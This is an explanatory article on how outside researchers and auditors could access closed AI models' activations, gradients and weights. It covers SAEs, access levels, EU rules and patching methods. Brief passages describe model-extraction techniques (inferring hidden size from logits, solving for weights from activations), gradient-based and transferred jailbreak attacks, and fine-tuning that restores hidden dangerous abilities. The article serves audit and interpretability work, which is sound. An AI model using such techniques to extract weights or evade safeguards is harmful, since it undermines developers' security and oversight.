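# Research interfaces to the internals of closed AI models: activations, features and steering

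## What a closed model computes and what its public interface leaves out

A closed AI model is one whose developer does not release its weights, the learned numbers that define it. Outsiders can use it only through the developer's service, usually an API (application programming interface), where they send in text and pay for the text that comes back. Anthropic's Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-6 and Google's Gemini are closed. Anyone may download and run an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3.1.

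Interpretability research studies how a model arrives at its output, using the numbers the model computes between receiving a prompt and producing a word. With an open-weight model, a researcher can record those numbers, change some of them and see how the text changes. With a closed model, the numbers exist only briefly on the developer's machines, and the API does not return them. A developer can still keep the weights private while running a researcher's experiment itself and sending back selected internal values. It is an open question which values a developer can provide this way and what research each of them supports.

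The lack of access to closed models' internals matters partly because researchers mostly study weak models. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 184 interpretability papers and recorded the largest open-weight model in each. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored under 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing earns 25%. Restricted access explains only part of this, since much better open-weight models were already available. The paper attributes it partly to the hardware and engineering that large models require.

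### One prompt, from tokens to text

Llama 3.1 8B is a small language model and, like nearly all current ones, a transformer. When it processes "The truth is the", a prompt from the same paper, software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here each word is one token. The model then looks up a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers, for each token.

These vectors pass through 32 layers of identical structure. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced the usual way of picturing this. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds something back. If h is a token's vector as it enters a layer, the layer does two sums:

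mid = h + attention(h)

h_next = mid + MLP(mid)

The attention step brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each token's vector alone. The code sketch on the blog Made of Bugs represents the model's whole state at any depth as one list of fixed-length vectors, one per token position. An activation is any vector the model computes at a given layer for a given token, whether in the residual stream or inside a layer.

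After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix, W_U, and gets a score for every token in its vocabulary, about 128,000 of them. These scores are the logits, z. A standard formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The logarithm of p_i is the log-probability of token i. The service draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the prompt and repeats the process. By the time the user receives this one new token, the model has computed 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers for each token position in the residual stream alone.

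Those intermediate numbers determine the token. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues set three middle-layer neurons (single numbers inside an MLP) to 10 at the last token of the prompt, and the model continued with "lie" instead of "truth".

Activations can also contain information about text the model has not yet written. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that converts an activation into a written description. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and applied the tool to the activation at the line break. The description pointed to "rabbit", the word that would end the second line, before the model had written any of that line. The log-probabilities at that position would have covered only candidates for the next token.

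The tool's descriptions sometimes include made-up details, so the description alone would be weak evidence. The researchers therefore replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, turned the difference between the two versions into a direction, and added that direction to the activation. This worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". Some of the results were clumsy, but the rhyme probably wouldn't have changed at all unless the activation played some part in it.

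### What the API returns

A sample reply in Anthropic's 2025 documentation contains the generated text, the model's name, the reason generation stopped, and the number of input and output tokens. Anthropic also offers a compatibility layer for programs written with OpenAI's software. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this layer ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves their field in the reply empty.

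OpenAI has given customers more access. Its reference page *Create chat completion* describes an option that returns log-probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens at each position. Another option, logit bias, lets the customer choose a token and a value from −100 to 100, which the service adds to that token's logit before sampling. Both options act only after the model's last layer has finished computing.

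OpenAI's newer models restrict access to log-probabilities. *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so those two return no log-probabilities.

Current models write out reasoning before they answer, but public interfaces don't return all of this text. OpenAI's *Create a model response* lists the reasoning tokens as an optional output only in encrypted form, which a program can pass back in a later turn but cannot read. Claude's API can return a summary of the reasoning.

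Google's reply format, described in Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse*, includes fields for the text, safety ratings, token counts, and the log-probabilities of the chosen tokens and their top alternatives. When Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini, Dong (2025) wrote in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". This is an overstatement, because log-probabilities show which tokens came close to being chosen at the final step, but not how the model's layers produced the scores. Google has since left them out of its newer Interactions API. When LossFunctionary asked about the omission on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, the reply was that it was "working as intended".

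Developers have some reason to be careful with log-probabilities. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that they can expose a model's hidden dimension d, the length of its residual stream vector. The model's last matrix multiplication produces the logits by multiplying W_U by a vector of d numbers, so the logits for different prompts can vary in at most d independent directions, however large the vocabulary is. Somebody who recovers enough sets of logits can count these directions and learn d. OpenAI does not give this or any other reason in the GPT-6 guide.

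| Value | What an ordinary commercial API does with it |
|---|---|
| Text of the answer | Returns it |
| Text of the reasoning | Returns a summary or an encrypted copy, or nothing |
| Log-probabilities | Returns a few per position for some models, none for others |
| Full set of logits | Keeps it; OpenAI lets customers of some models add a bias |
| Activations, including the residual stream | Discards them |
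| Gradients | Does not compute them |
| Weights | Keeps them |

### Forward passes, backward passes and weights

The run from tokens up to logits is the forward pass, and it is all that a service needs in order to sell text. Gradients come from a second computation, the backward pass. The researcher first chooses a single number that depends on the output, for instance s, the logit of "lie" minus the logit of "truth". The software then works back from s through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus, and finds how much s would change for a small change in each activation and each weight. If g is the gradient at some activation h, then for a small nudge δ:

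s(h + δ) ≈ s(h) + g · δ

Suppose h had only three numbers and g were (0.5, 0, −1). Adding 0.1 to the first number would raise s by about 0.05, while adding 0.1 to the second would do nothing. A single backward pass gives this information for every activation in the model. Without gradients, a researcher would have to change the numbers one at a time. The backward pass takes roughly twice the arithmetic of the forward pass, and the machine must keep the forward pass's activations in memory. A provider has to build this capability deliberately, because a system made for serving customers does not include it.

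A developer can share or withhold a model's weights, activations and outputs separately. The weights are the same for every prompt. Anyone with a copy can run the model, compute every activation and gradient, retrain it and strip out its safeguards, and the developer cannot get the copy back. Activations are specific to each prompt. A researcher with the layer-20 vectors for a thousand sentences can train a probe, a small classifier that detects a property such as deception, but she cannot run the model on another sentence without the developer. Outputs contain less information still, because many different activations would lead to the same word. The separation is imperfect, as the leak of the hidden dimension shows, but it is good enough to make sharing activations without weights worth considering.

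Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues find papers in which researchers inspect activations, intervene on them, collect gradients and modify the weights. A developer could permit any one of these operations and refuse the rest.

### Sparse autoencoders and features

A raw activation is hard to read. Its individual numbers rarely correspond to anything a person would recognise, and a concept usually shows up as a direction, a particular mixture of many numbers. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a common tool for finding such directions. It is a small network that researchers train on a great many activations from one place in one model, and it rewrites each activation h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. It does so in two steps:

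f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

h' = W_dec f + b_dec

The SAE learns W_enc, b_enc, W_dec and b_dec during training. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry in the list f is the strength of one feature in h. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and h' is the reconstruction of h from the active features. Training pushes h' towards h and penalises large or numerous entries in f, so most entries are zero. The error, h − h', is the part of h that the SAE fails to capture.

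A toy case makes this concrete. Let the activation be h = (3, 1, −0.5), and let the SAE have four features, with these directions and made-up labels:

| Feature | Direction | W_enc h | After adding b_enc = −0.5 | Strength f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "rabbit" | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2, "rhyme" | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3, "Russian" | (0, 0, 1) | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| 4, "legal text" | (−1, 1, 0) | −2 | −2.5 | 0 |

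For simplicity, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, and b_dec is zero. Two features are active, so the reconstruction is 2.5 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1, 0) = (2.5, 0.5, 0), which leaves an error of (0.5, 0.5, −0.5).

The error has two causes. The bias of −0.5, which keeps weak features inactive, also lowers both active features by 0.5. The −0.5 in the third component is lost because no feature in the SAE's dictionary points in that direction. Someone who saw only the labels and strengths would read "rabbit, strongly; rhyme, a little" and could not tell that anything was missing.

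Real SAEs have thousands or millions of features. A feature dictionary is the full set of features for one place in one model, along with their labels. A person or another model writes each label by reading the passages on which the feature is most active and guessing what they have in common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that labeling can be difficult and that SAE features have unpredictable gaps in coverage.

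One overall measure of the loss is the fraction of variance explained. It equals one minus the ratio of the average squared error to the average squared distance of activations from their mean. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the mean. SAEs remain in use despite their gaps, and a June 2026 post in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* still describes them as "a valuable tool".

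### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Writers on AI auditing sort these arrangements under three labels that they borrowed from software testing. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define them roughly as follows:

- Black-box access: the user designs inputs, sends them in and studies the outputs.
- Grey-box access: the user also gets limited internal information, for example activations or sampling probabilities.
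- White-box access: the user has the full system, including weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune, that is, to train the model further.

Charnock and colleagues use nearly the same definitions two years later, but others define the categories differently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes the training procedure and the source code in white-box access, while Casper and colleagues classify them separately as "outside-the-box" access.

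By these definitions, an API that returns log-probabilities already counts as grey-box, so an older OpenAI model such as GPT-4o can fall into a more open category than GPT-6 Astra, even though neither exposes any activations. Casper and colleagues give neuron activations as an example of grey-box information, but their table of techniques lists mechanistic interpretability, the detailed study of a model's internal workings, as impossible with grey-box access. They explain that grey-box access varies widely and that the table uses sampling probabilities as its example. That is reasonable, but it means that two services with the same label can support very different research.

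They also describe a form of grey-box access that is close to white-box, which they call "de facto white-box" access. The user can run any process on the model indirectly, and their table lists every white-box technique as possible, including gradient-based attacks and fine-tuning, except copying the weights. No ordinary commercial API comes close to this. Levels of access in between differ in whether the developer permits users to read activations, overwrite them, obtain gradients or inspect weights.

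## Proposals for graded research access

Most proposals for access between black-box and white-box rest on the idea that a developer can let people use a model without giving them a copy. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) named this idea and described how it might work. Shevlane cited OpenAI's GPT-3 API, which only approved customers could use, as an early example.

Shevlane starts by observing that a model is both a tool and information that people can copy and share. People can publish some ordinary facts and keep others private, but this works badly for a model, because anyone who knows enough to use it for good also knows enough to misuse it. Microsoft researchers had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive text. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users then either couldn't generate any text or found substitute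 code online and had the full chatbot.

Under structured access, the developer ideally keeps the model on its own servers and sets two kinds of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model, or building their own version, to get around the use controls. The developer can also withdraw access.

Shevlane wanted outside researchers to run interpretability tests through such an interface, and asked how deep these tests could go before the researchers learned enough to recreate the model. They might be able to study specific neurons, or only something coarser, such as the activations of whole layers. He suggested letting researchers upload an analysis tool, which the developer would run before sending back the results. Alternatively, the interface could give deeper access to approved researchers who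 agreed not to share anything that would help others recreate the model. Uploading a tool exposes less, but it suits researchers who already know what to measure better than those who are still exploring.

One objection is that, under graded access, developers would decide who may study their models and could turn away the researchers most likely to find problems. Shevlane responds that governments could require developers to allow some minimum of interpretability research, or that a central body could host many developers' models and decide who gets access.

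### What access researchers use and want

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, tried to find out what an interface for researchers should offer. They reviewed 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. To find the papers, they took safety work published since 2020 by Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and two smaller organisations, Redwood Research and Conjecture, and then added relevant papers that cited it. They sorted the forms of access into five categories:

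- Sampling: sending prompts and getting text back, seeing logits or probabilities, and choosing the algorithm that picks each token.
- Fine-tuning: on the researcher's examples, with a loss function (a measure of error) of her own, or by reinforcement learning.
- Inspecting: reading weights, activations, attention patterns, gradients or the residual stream, or running a calculation on them.
- Modifying: changing weights, activations or the residual stream while the model runs.
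- "Meta" access: training data, snapshots from different stages of training, families of related models, and facts such as the model's size.

Researchers can modify a model's internals without being able to inspect them. In an ablation, for example, a researcher sets part of the model to zero, or to its average value, and watches how the output changes. She doesn't need to see the numbers she has replaced. Bucknall and Trager point out that a researcher could also train a probe on activations without being able to view them. A developer that refuses to release raw activations could therefore still support some of the research that depends on them.

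Of the 25 interpretability papers in the review, 14 studied a model built by the researchers or their organisation, nine used open-weight models and two used a mixture. None relied on an API alone, whereas five of the 15 papers on evaluating models did. These counts reflect the access available as well as the access researchers needed. When Bucknall and Trager catalogued the APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in August 2023, none let customers inspect or modify a model's internals, so nobody could have done such work through them. The search also began with papers from AI companies, whose staff are most likely to have internal access.

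In interviews, seven of the researchers, all based mainly in universities, said access was a major factor in which projects they pursued. One said that for interpretability "you'd need everything", including full code access, and that an API might be enough one day but wasn't yet. Another thought that causal tracing, which maps where in a model a computation happens, could work without showing anyone the actual numbers. A more pessimistic interviewee, asked the same question, said any such arrangement would reveal a lot about the architecture, such as the number and size of the model's components.

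Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build "research APIs" with these functions:

- information about which model is running, its size, its fine-tuning and its training data
- logits, and a choice of sampling algorithms
- continued access to older versions, so that others can repeat an experiment
- supervised fine-tuning at least, with an account of the procedure, and more flexible fine-tuning for trusted researchers
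- families of models that differ in one respect, such as size

The list includes no functions for inspecting or modifying internals, although the same study found that interpretability research needs the most access of any field it covered. Bucknall and Trager left these functions out because internals are sensitive and the methods that use them were at an early stage.

The sensitivity is partly a matter of simple algebra. Much of a transformer's work consists of multiplying a vector x by a matrix of weights W to get another vector, y = Wx. Suppose W is a secret 2 × 2 matrix and an interface returns both x and y:

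- x = (1, 0) gives y = (2, 0)
- x = (0, 1) gives y = (1, 3)

These two outputs are the columns of W, so the researcher now knows all four weights. She usually can't choose such simple inputs, but any two that aren't multiples of each other would let her solve for W. If x has 4,096 numbers, like a token's vector in Llama 3.1 8B, she needs 4,096 inputs, none of which is a combination of the others. Each token supplies one, so a text of a few thousand words might be enough, ignoring rounding errors. Bucknall and Trager therefore warn that someone with comprehensive access to activations could infer the weights approximately "without significant difficulty".

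This method depends on the access being "comprehensive". It would fail if the interface returned only the residual stream at a single layer, because the researcher would not see each matrix's inputs and outputs. More elaborate attacks might still work. But the algebra suggests that Shevlane was right to distinguish whole layers from finer detail, and that a developer can reduce the leak by limiting which activations it returns and how many.

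The other reason for leaving internals out, that the methods were immature, has weakened since 2023. One interviewee said that year that no interpretability technique was mature enough to run on the largest models. By 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues were turning the activations of Claude Opus 4.6 into written descriptions, though they had the developer's own access.

Even in 2023, opinion was not settled. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023), which Bucknall and Trager co-wrote, also recommended a research API, but this time the list of what outside scrutineers may need included activations, attention and embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens). The paper warned that evaluation methods based on internals were at an early stage. It suggested that a company, a government body or a partnership of the two could build the API and that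 a third party could run it. This would address a problem raised elsewhere in the paper, that whoever controls access can in practice veto any scrutiny.

### The argument that auditors need more than black-box access

Casper and colleagues considered auditors, who have to judge whether a particular model is safe, rather than researchers in general. They begin with the fact that a model has far too many possible inputs to test them all. A black-box audit can show that a failure exists, but without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can show that there are none. The auditor's choice of prompts also affects the result, and a developer that knows the test can train the model to pass it without fixing the underlying flaw.

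White-box access gives auditors better ways to search for failures. With gradients, an algorithm can work out which changes to an input would make a harmful output more likely. This is harder for text than for images, because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts. One solution is a latent-space attack, which changes the model's activations directly. Casper and colleagues argue that some failures are easier to find this way, and that auditors can be more confident in a model that withstands such attacks.

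"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" notes that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running a gradient-based attack on an open-weight model and then trying the resulting prompts on the closed one. The paper takes this as evidence that white-box methods are better, but the result also means that an auditor can get some of the benefit without access to the closed model's gradients.

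Safety training often hides a dangerous ability without removing it. An auditor who can fine-tune the model can also check for this, because further training on a small number of harmful examples can bring the ability back.

The interpretability part of the argument depends most on activations. Casper and colleagues take the example of an auditor who worries that a model tells conservatives and liberals what each wants to hear. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect answers and look for signs of pandering. With activations, the auditor could train a probe to tell which side the user is on. If no probe could do so, the model would have no basis for treating the two groups differently. The logic is sound, but the test would rarely clear a model, because a capable model that has just read "I'm a conservative" almost certainly represents that fact somewhere, whether or not it panders.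 A probe might also fail only because the auditor chose the wrong layer or too simple a classifier.

The most common objection concerns leaks. Casper and colleagues answer with three kinds of safeguards:

- Technical: the auditor gets "de facto white-box" access through an API. In one version, she develops her tests on a mock model and mock data, and then submits them to run on the real ones.
- Physical: the auditor works on the developer's premises in a secure environment.
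- Legal: contracts and professional rules bind auditors to secrecy, as in finance.

They argue that these could reduce the risk to about the level that developers already accept from their own employees, who may take knowledge with them to a competitor. But they also say that designing an API that is comprehensive, flexible and secure at once was still an open research problem when they wrote.

A second difficulty is the resources that deeper access requires. Bucknall and Trager expected the money and computing power needed to be a strong deterrent unless developers gained something from the research. Charnock and colleagues add that safeguards take up staff time, and that a company may not employ anyone who knows how to set them up. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities in person, as evidence that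 other industries bear such burdens. The comparison is limited because nuclear inspections are backed by treaties, whereas AI companies could refuse access in 2024. Casper and colleagues admit that developers have strong incentives to refuse, since an audit might expose weaknesses that damage their reputation or make them legally liable.

The objection that the methods aren't ready is harder to dismiss. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees was fairly confident that no interpretability work at the time could support confident claims about safety. Casper and colleagues concede that probes and similar tools are imperfect and that nobody yet knows how to scale up a thorough analysis of a model's workings. They also grant that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones. But the objection applies mainly to interpretability. Gradient-based attacks and fine-tuning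 were already well established in 2024, so a sceptic about interpretability would still have reason to want auditors to be able to use them.

### Access levels AL1 to AL3

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues, with Casper among them, turned these ideas into a scale for one purpose: testing whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as helping to build weapons. They treat model access, information about the model, and time as separate matters, and combine them into three levels. Each level includes everything in the one below. For model access, they are:

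- AL1 (black-box): the evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers and the chain of thought, meaning the model's written reasoning. She can also test versions from different points in training and a version without training to refuse harmful requests, and can switch off the filters on inputs and outputs.
- AL2 (grey-box): the evaluator can also fine-tune the model on her own data, change the sampling algorithm, and see log-probabilities and the filters' responses.
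- AL3 (white-box): the evaluator can also view and change the model's internal states, with full access to activations, gradients and logits. She can fine-tune with her own loss function and study the filters directly.

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for cases such as release decisions that depend on the evaluation. They propose at least 20 business days for AL1 and AL2, and more for AL3. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

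Activations and gradients are therefore both at AL3. This is slightly odd for activations, because the paper's general definition of grey-box access includes "inner neuron activations" but its list for AL2 omits them. A developer could provide everything in AL2 without disclosing any activations.

The placement depends partly on security, since activations and gradients make it easier to reverse-engineer a model. It also depends on precedent. Charnock and colleagues wanted their levels to match three standards in the EU's Code of Practice: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. They reasoned that white-box access goes beyond the state of the art because no outside evaluator had yet tried it on a closed model. (This was before the on-site programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic began late in 2026.)

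Under this reasoning, developers' past reluctance limits what anyone can expect of them now. Charnock and colleagues say that the Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, and that researchers had long been using activations and gradients on open-weight models. One could reasonably argue, then, that AL3 was already the state of the art. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the Code leaves room for disagreement and that their levels will need to change as practice changes.

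### What EU rules say about activations

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers evaluators brought in by a developer. *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), from the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, summarises the relevant appendices. Developers that sign the Code must have independent outside evaluators assess a model for systemic risk, unless the model is comparably safe to one already assessed or they can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. They must also give these evaluators adequate access, and the summary lists activations, gradients, logits and chains of thought as examples.

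On this summary, the Code names activations as an example rather than a requirement. Charnock and colleagues treat AL1, which includes no internals, as the minimum under the Code, and activations as something signatories may provide in addition. The Code is also optional. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that a developer may show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

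Article 92 of the Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model, either to check compliance when the documents it has obtained aren't sufficient or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A developer that refuses can face a fine. The article doesn't mention activations, gradients or weights.

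In July 2026, the European Commission filled in some of the detail with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Under the regulation, a request may cover the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and access to "inspect and modify the system state" while someone is using the model. It may include everything the developer's own employees can access, and more. The Commission can set minimum requirements for speed and can require the developer to turn off logging of what the evaluators do.

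The regulation doesn't mention "activations" either, but they are part of a model's state while it runs, so the natural reading is that the Commission can ask to read and change them. Access to the weights would in any case let its experts compute every activation and gradient themselves. On paper, this access goes further than any of the researchers' proposals.

Access under this power must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation, and the experts must be independent of the developer and keep what they learn confidential. Only the Commission can use the power, so a university group that wants to study how a closed model represents deception would have to join an official evaluation or persuade the developer to grant access.

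The table compares what each scheme would let outsiders do. "Not stated" means that the scheme, as described above, leaves the matter open.

| Scheme | Who gets access | Read activations | Change activations | Gradients | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane: structured access | Approved researchers | Perhaps, by layer | Not stated | Not stated | Withheld |
| Bucknall and Trager: research API | Trusted researchers | No | No | No | Withheld |
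| Anderljung and colleagues: research API | Qualified outside scrutineers | If needed | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Casper and colleagues: "de facto white-box" access | Auditors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usable through the interface, but not copyable |
| Charnock and colleagues: AL1 | Outside evaluators | No | No | No | Withheld |
| Charnock and colleagues: AL2 | Outside evaluators | No | No | No | Withheld, but evaluators can fine-tune |
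| Charnock and colleagues: AL3 | Outside evaluators | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not stated; evaluators can fine-tune with their own loss function |
| EU Code of Practice | Evaluators working with the developer | Named as an example | Not stated | Named as an example | Not stated |
| EU AI Act, Article 92, with the 2026 regulation | The Commission and its experts | Not named, but "system state" probably covers them | Not named, but "system state" probably covers them | Not named, but computable from the weights | On request |

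## Which interpretability methods need which kinds of access

Some interpretability methods only need a model's activations. Others change an activation while the model runs, or use gradients or weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also list methods that train supplementary models, such as SAEs. A developer doesn't have to permit this training separately, because a researcher who has the activations can do it on her own machines.

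Many methods also need a precise measure of the output, usually the difference between two logits. Log-probabilities work just as well. To turn logits into log-probabilities, the softmax subtracts the same amount from all of them, and this amount cancels:

log p_i − log p_j = z_i − z_j

If an interface let researchers change activations but returned only text, they would have to sample many answers to estimate how each change affected the output probabilities, and they would miss most small effects. GPT-6 Astra returns no log-probabilities, so internal access to a model like it would be much less useful unless the developer restored them.

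### Methods that read activations

A probe is a rule for scoring activations, learned from labelled examples. The simplest kind uses the difference between the average activations of two groups as a direction. Suppose the average is (2, 1, 0) for lies and (1, 1, 1) for true statements. The direction w is then (1, 0, −1), and the score of a new activation h is w · h. Lies score 2 on average and true statements score 0, so an activation of (3, 0, 1), which scores 2, looks like a lie.

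Probing requires only read access to activations. But a working probe shows only that the information is present at the layer being probed. To find out whether the model uses that information, the researcher has to change the activation and see what happens to the output.

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no labelled examples. It treats an activation from a middle layer as if it had come from the last one, and returns a ranked list of tokens:

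logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here norm is the rescaling that the model applies to its final vector before multiplying it by W_U. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* explains that this works because each layer adds to the same running vector without replacing it. The weakness it points out is that early layers may not represent things the way the last layer expects.

The logit lens also needs some of the model's weights, namely the unembedding matrix W_U, which has over 500 million numbers in Llama 3.1 8B. A developer could avoid sharing this matrix by doing the multiplication itself and returning the tokens.

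Training an SAE also requires only reading activations, but far more of them. Training computes gradients only for the SAE, so the developer never has to run a backward pass through the model. A researcher can then apply the trained SAE to one activation at a time.

### Activation patching and ablation

Activation patching tests what an activation causes. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, explains it with two prompts for GPT-2 Small, an early 12-layer language model:

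- Clean: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", where the right answer is "Mary".
- Corrupted: the same sentence with "Mary gave the bag to", where the right answer is "John".

The researcher measures the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". She runs the clean prompt and records its activations. She then runs the corrupted prompt, but replaces the residual stream at one layer and one token with the vector from the clean run, and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. If the answer flips to "Mary", that one vector was enough to carry the information about who gave the bag.

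Repeating this for every layer and token produces a map. In the early layers, the patch has a large effect only at the name before "gave", which is the one word that differs between the prompts. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Nanda stresses that the map shows where the information is, not what the model computes with it.

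*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists "interchange intervention", "causal tracing" and "resample ablation" among the other names for activation patching. Ordinary ablation tests whether the model needs an activation, while patching a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient, which Nanda regards as stronger evidence.

Ablation to zero requires only write access to activations. Patching also requires read access, but the developer's software can do the reading for the researcher. She could name two prompts, a layer and a token, and the software could copy the activation vector from one prompt's run into the other's and return the new logit difference without sending her any activations.

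### Attribution patching: 8,000 runs or three

Exact patching is slow because each patch needs its own run. For a model with 80 layers and a prompt of 100 tokens, patching the residual stream at every layer and token takes 80 × 100 = 8,000 patched forward passes, plus one clean and one corrupted run. A patch at layer 60 leaves the first 59 layers unchanged, so the software can reuse their results. It can also skip patches before the first token that differs between the two prompts, because they have no effect. But a single pair of prompts still takes thousands of passes.

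Finer maps take many more passes. An attention head is one of several parallel units inside a layer's attention step. If each layer has 64 heads, as in Llama 3.1 70B, patching every head at every token takes 512,000 passes. *AtP* (2024) notes that a state-of-the-art model may have billions of places to patch.

Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, replaces all these runs with an estimate. It needs three passes in total:

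1. A forward pass on the clean prompt, to record its activations.
2. A forward pass on the corrupted prompt, to record its activations.
3. A backward pass on the corrupted prompt, to get the gradient of the measure at every activation.

The estimated effect of patching one activation is then

effect ≈ (h_clean − h_corrupted) · g

where g is the gradient at h_corrupted. Suppose the corrupted activation is (1, 2, 0), the clean one is (1.4, 2, −0.2) and the gradient is (0.5, 0, −1). The difference between the activations is (0.4, 0, −0.2), so the estimate is 0.2 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.4. The same arithmetic gives all 8,000 estimates. Since a backward pass costs about as much as two forward passes, the whole job costs about four forward passes, or roughly 2,000 times less than exact patching. For heads in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, Nanda puts the saving at about 30,000 times.

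*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) extended this to the connections between components, estimating the effect of every connection from the same three passes. The method recovered circuits, the small sets of components behind a behaviour, better than an automated search that tested each connection in a separate run.

Attribution patching needs gradients with respect to activations. In Bucknall and Trager's list of forms of access, "gradients" means gradients with respect to the model's weights, which are used in training, so a developer could offer those and still not support attribution patching. A developer could also multiply the activation gradients by the differences in activations itself and return one number per patch, so that the researcher would see neither the gradients nor the activations.

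### When the gradient estimate fails

The estimate assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change, which is reasonable for small changes. Nanda found that the estimate worked fairly well for small pieces, such as the output of a single head, and badly for the whole residual stream. The 8,000-patch example above maps the residual stream, so it shows the method's speed in a case where its accuracy is poor.

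Gradient-based estimates of a patch's effect are known to fail in some cases involving attention. Suppose a head divides its attention between two earlier tokens, and the weight on the first is 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), where s is the difference between their scores. In the corrupted run, s is 6 and the weight is 0.998. In the clean run, s is −2 and the weight is 0.119. Patching in the clean value of s therefore lowers the weight by 0.88. But the curve is almost flat at s = 6, with a slope of only 0.0025. Multiplying that slope by the change of −8 gives an estimate of −0.02, about one-fortieth of the true effect.

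A head like this is "saturated". The attribution map would show almost nothing for it, so a researcher who trusted the map would overlook an important component. Nanda considers a missed component worse than a false alarm, because attribution patching is mostly a way to decide where to look more closely.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared attribution patching's estimates with exact patching in models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the full range of effects, depending on the model and the task. On Llama 3.1 8B, it was about 20% on two tasks and 53% on recalling facts. In GPT-2, attribution patching ranked one head 27th in importance, while exact patching ranked it seventh.

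They traced most of the error to how the later layers respond to the patch. The nonlinearity at the patched component itself contributed little, so earlier corrections that looked only there couldn't fix it. Their own correction adds a term for how the gradient changes along the way:

effect ≈ g · δ + ½ δᵀ H δ

Here δ is the difference between the two activations and H contains the second derivatives of the measure. The extra term takes one more backward pass per component. On Llama 3.1 8B, it cut the error for a task like the John and Mary one from 20% to 8%, and splitting the correction into five small steps reduced it to 4%. The correction hardly helped on recalling facts, where even five steps reduced the error only from 53% to 49%.

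The attention example shows why small steps matter. Adding the second-order term improves the estimate only from −0.02 to −0.10, because the steep part of the curve is hard to predict from its start. Using the slope at the halfway point, s = 2, gives −0.84, close to the true −0.88. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) likewise found that gradients taken at the midpoint were more accurate at most places in the network.

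To get a gradient at the midpoint, the researcher has to set the activation to a value that neither prompt produced, then run the backward pass with that value in place, so she needs to write activations and read gradients in the same run. An endpoint that only returned gradients for ordinary prompts would support the basic estimate but not this correction.

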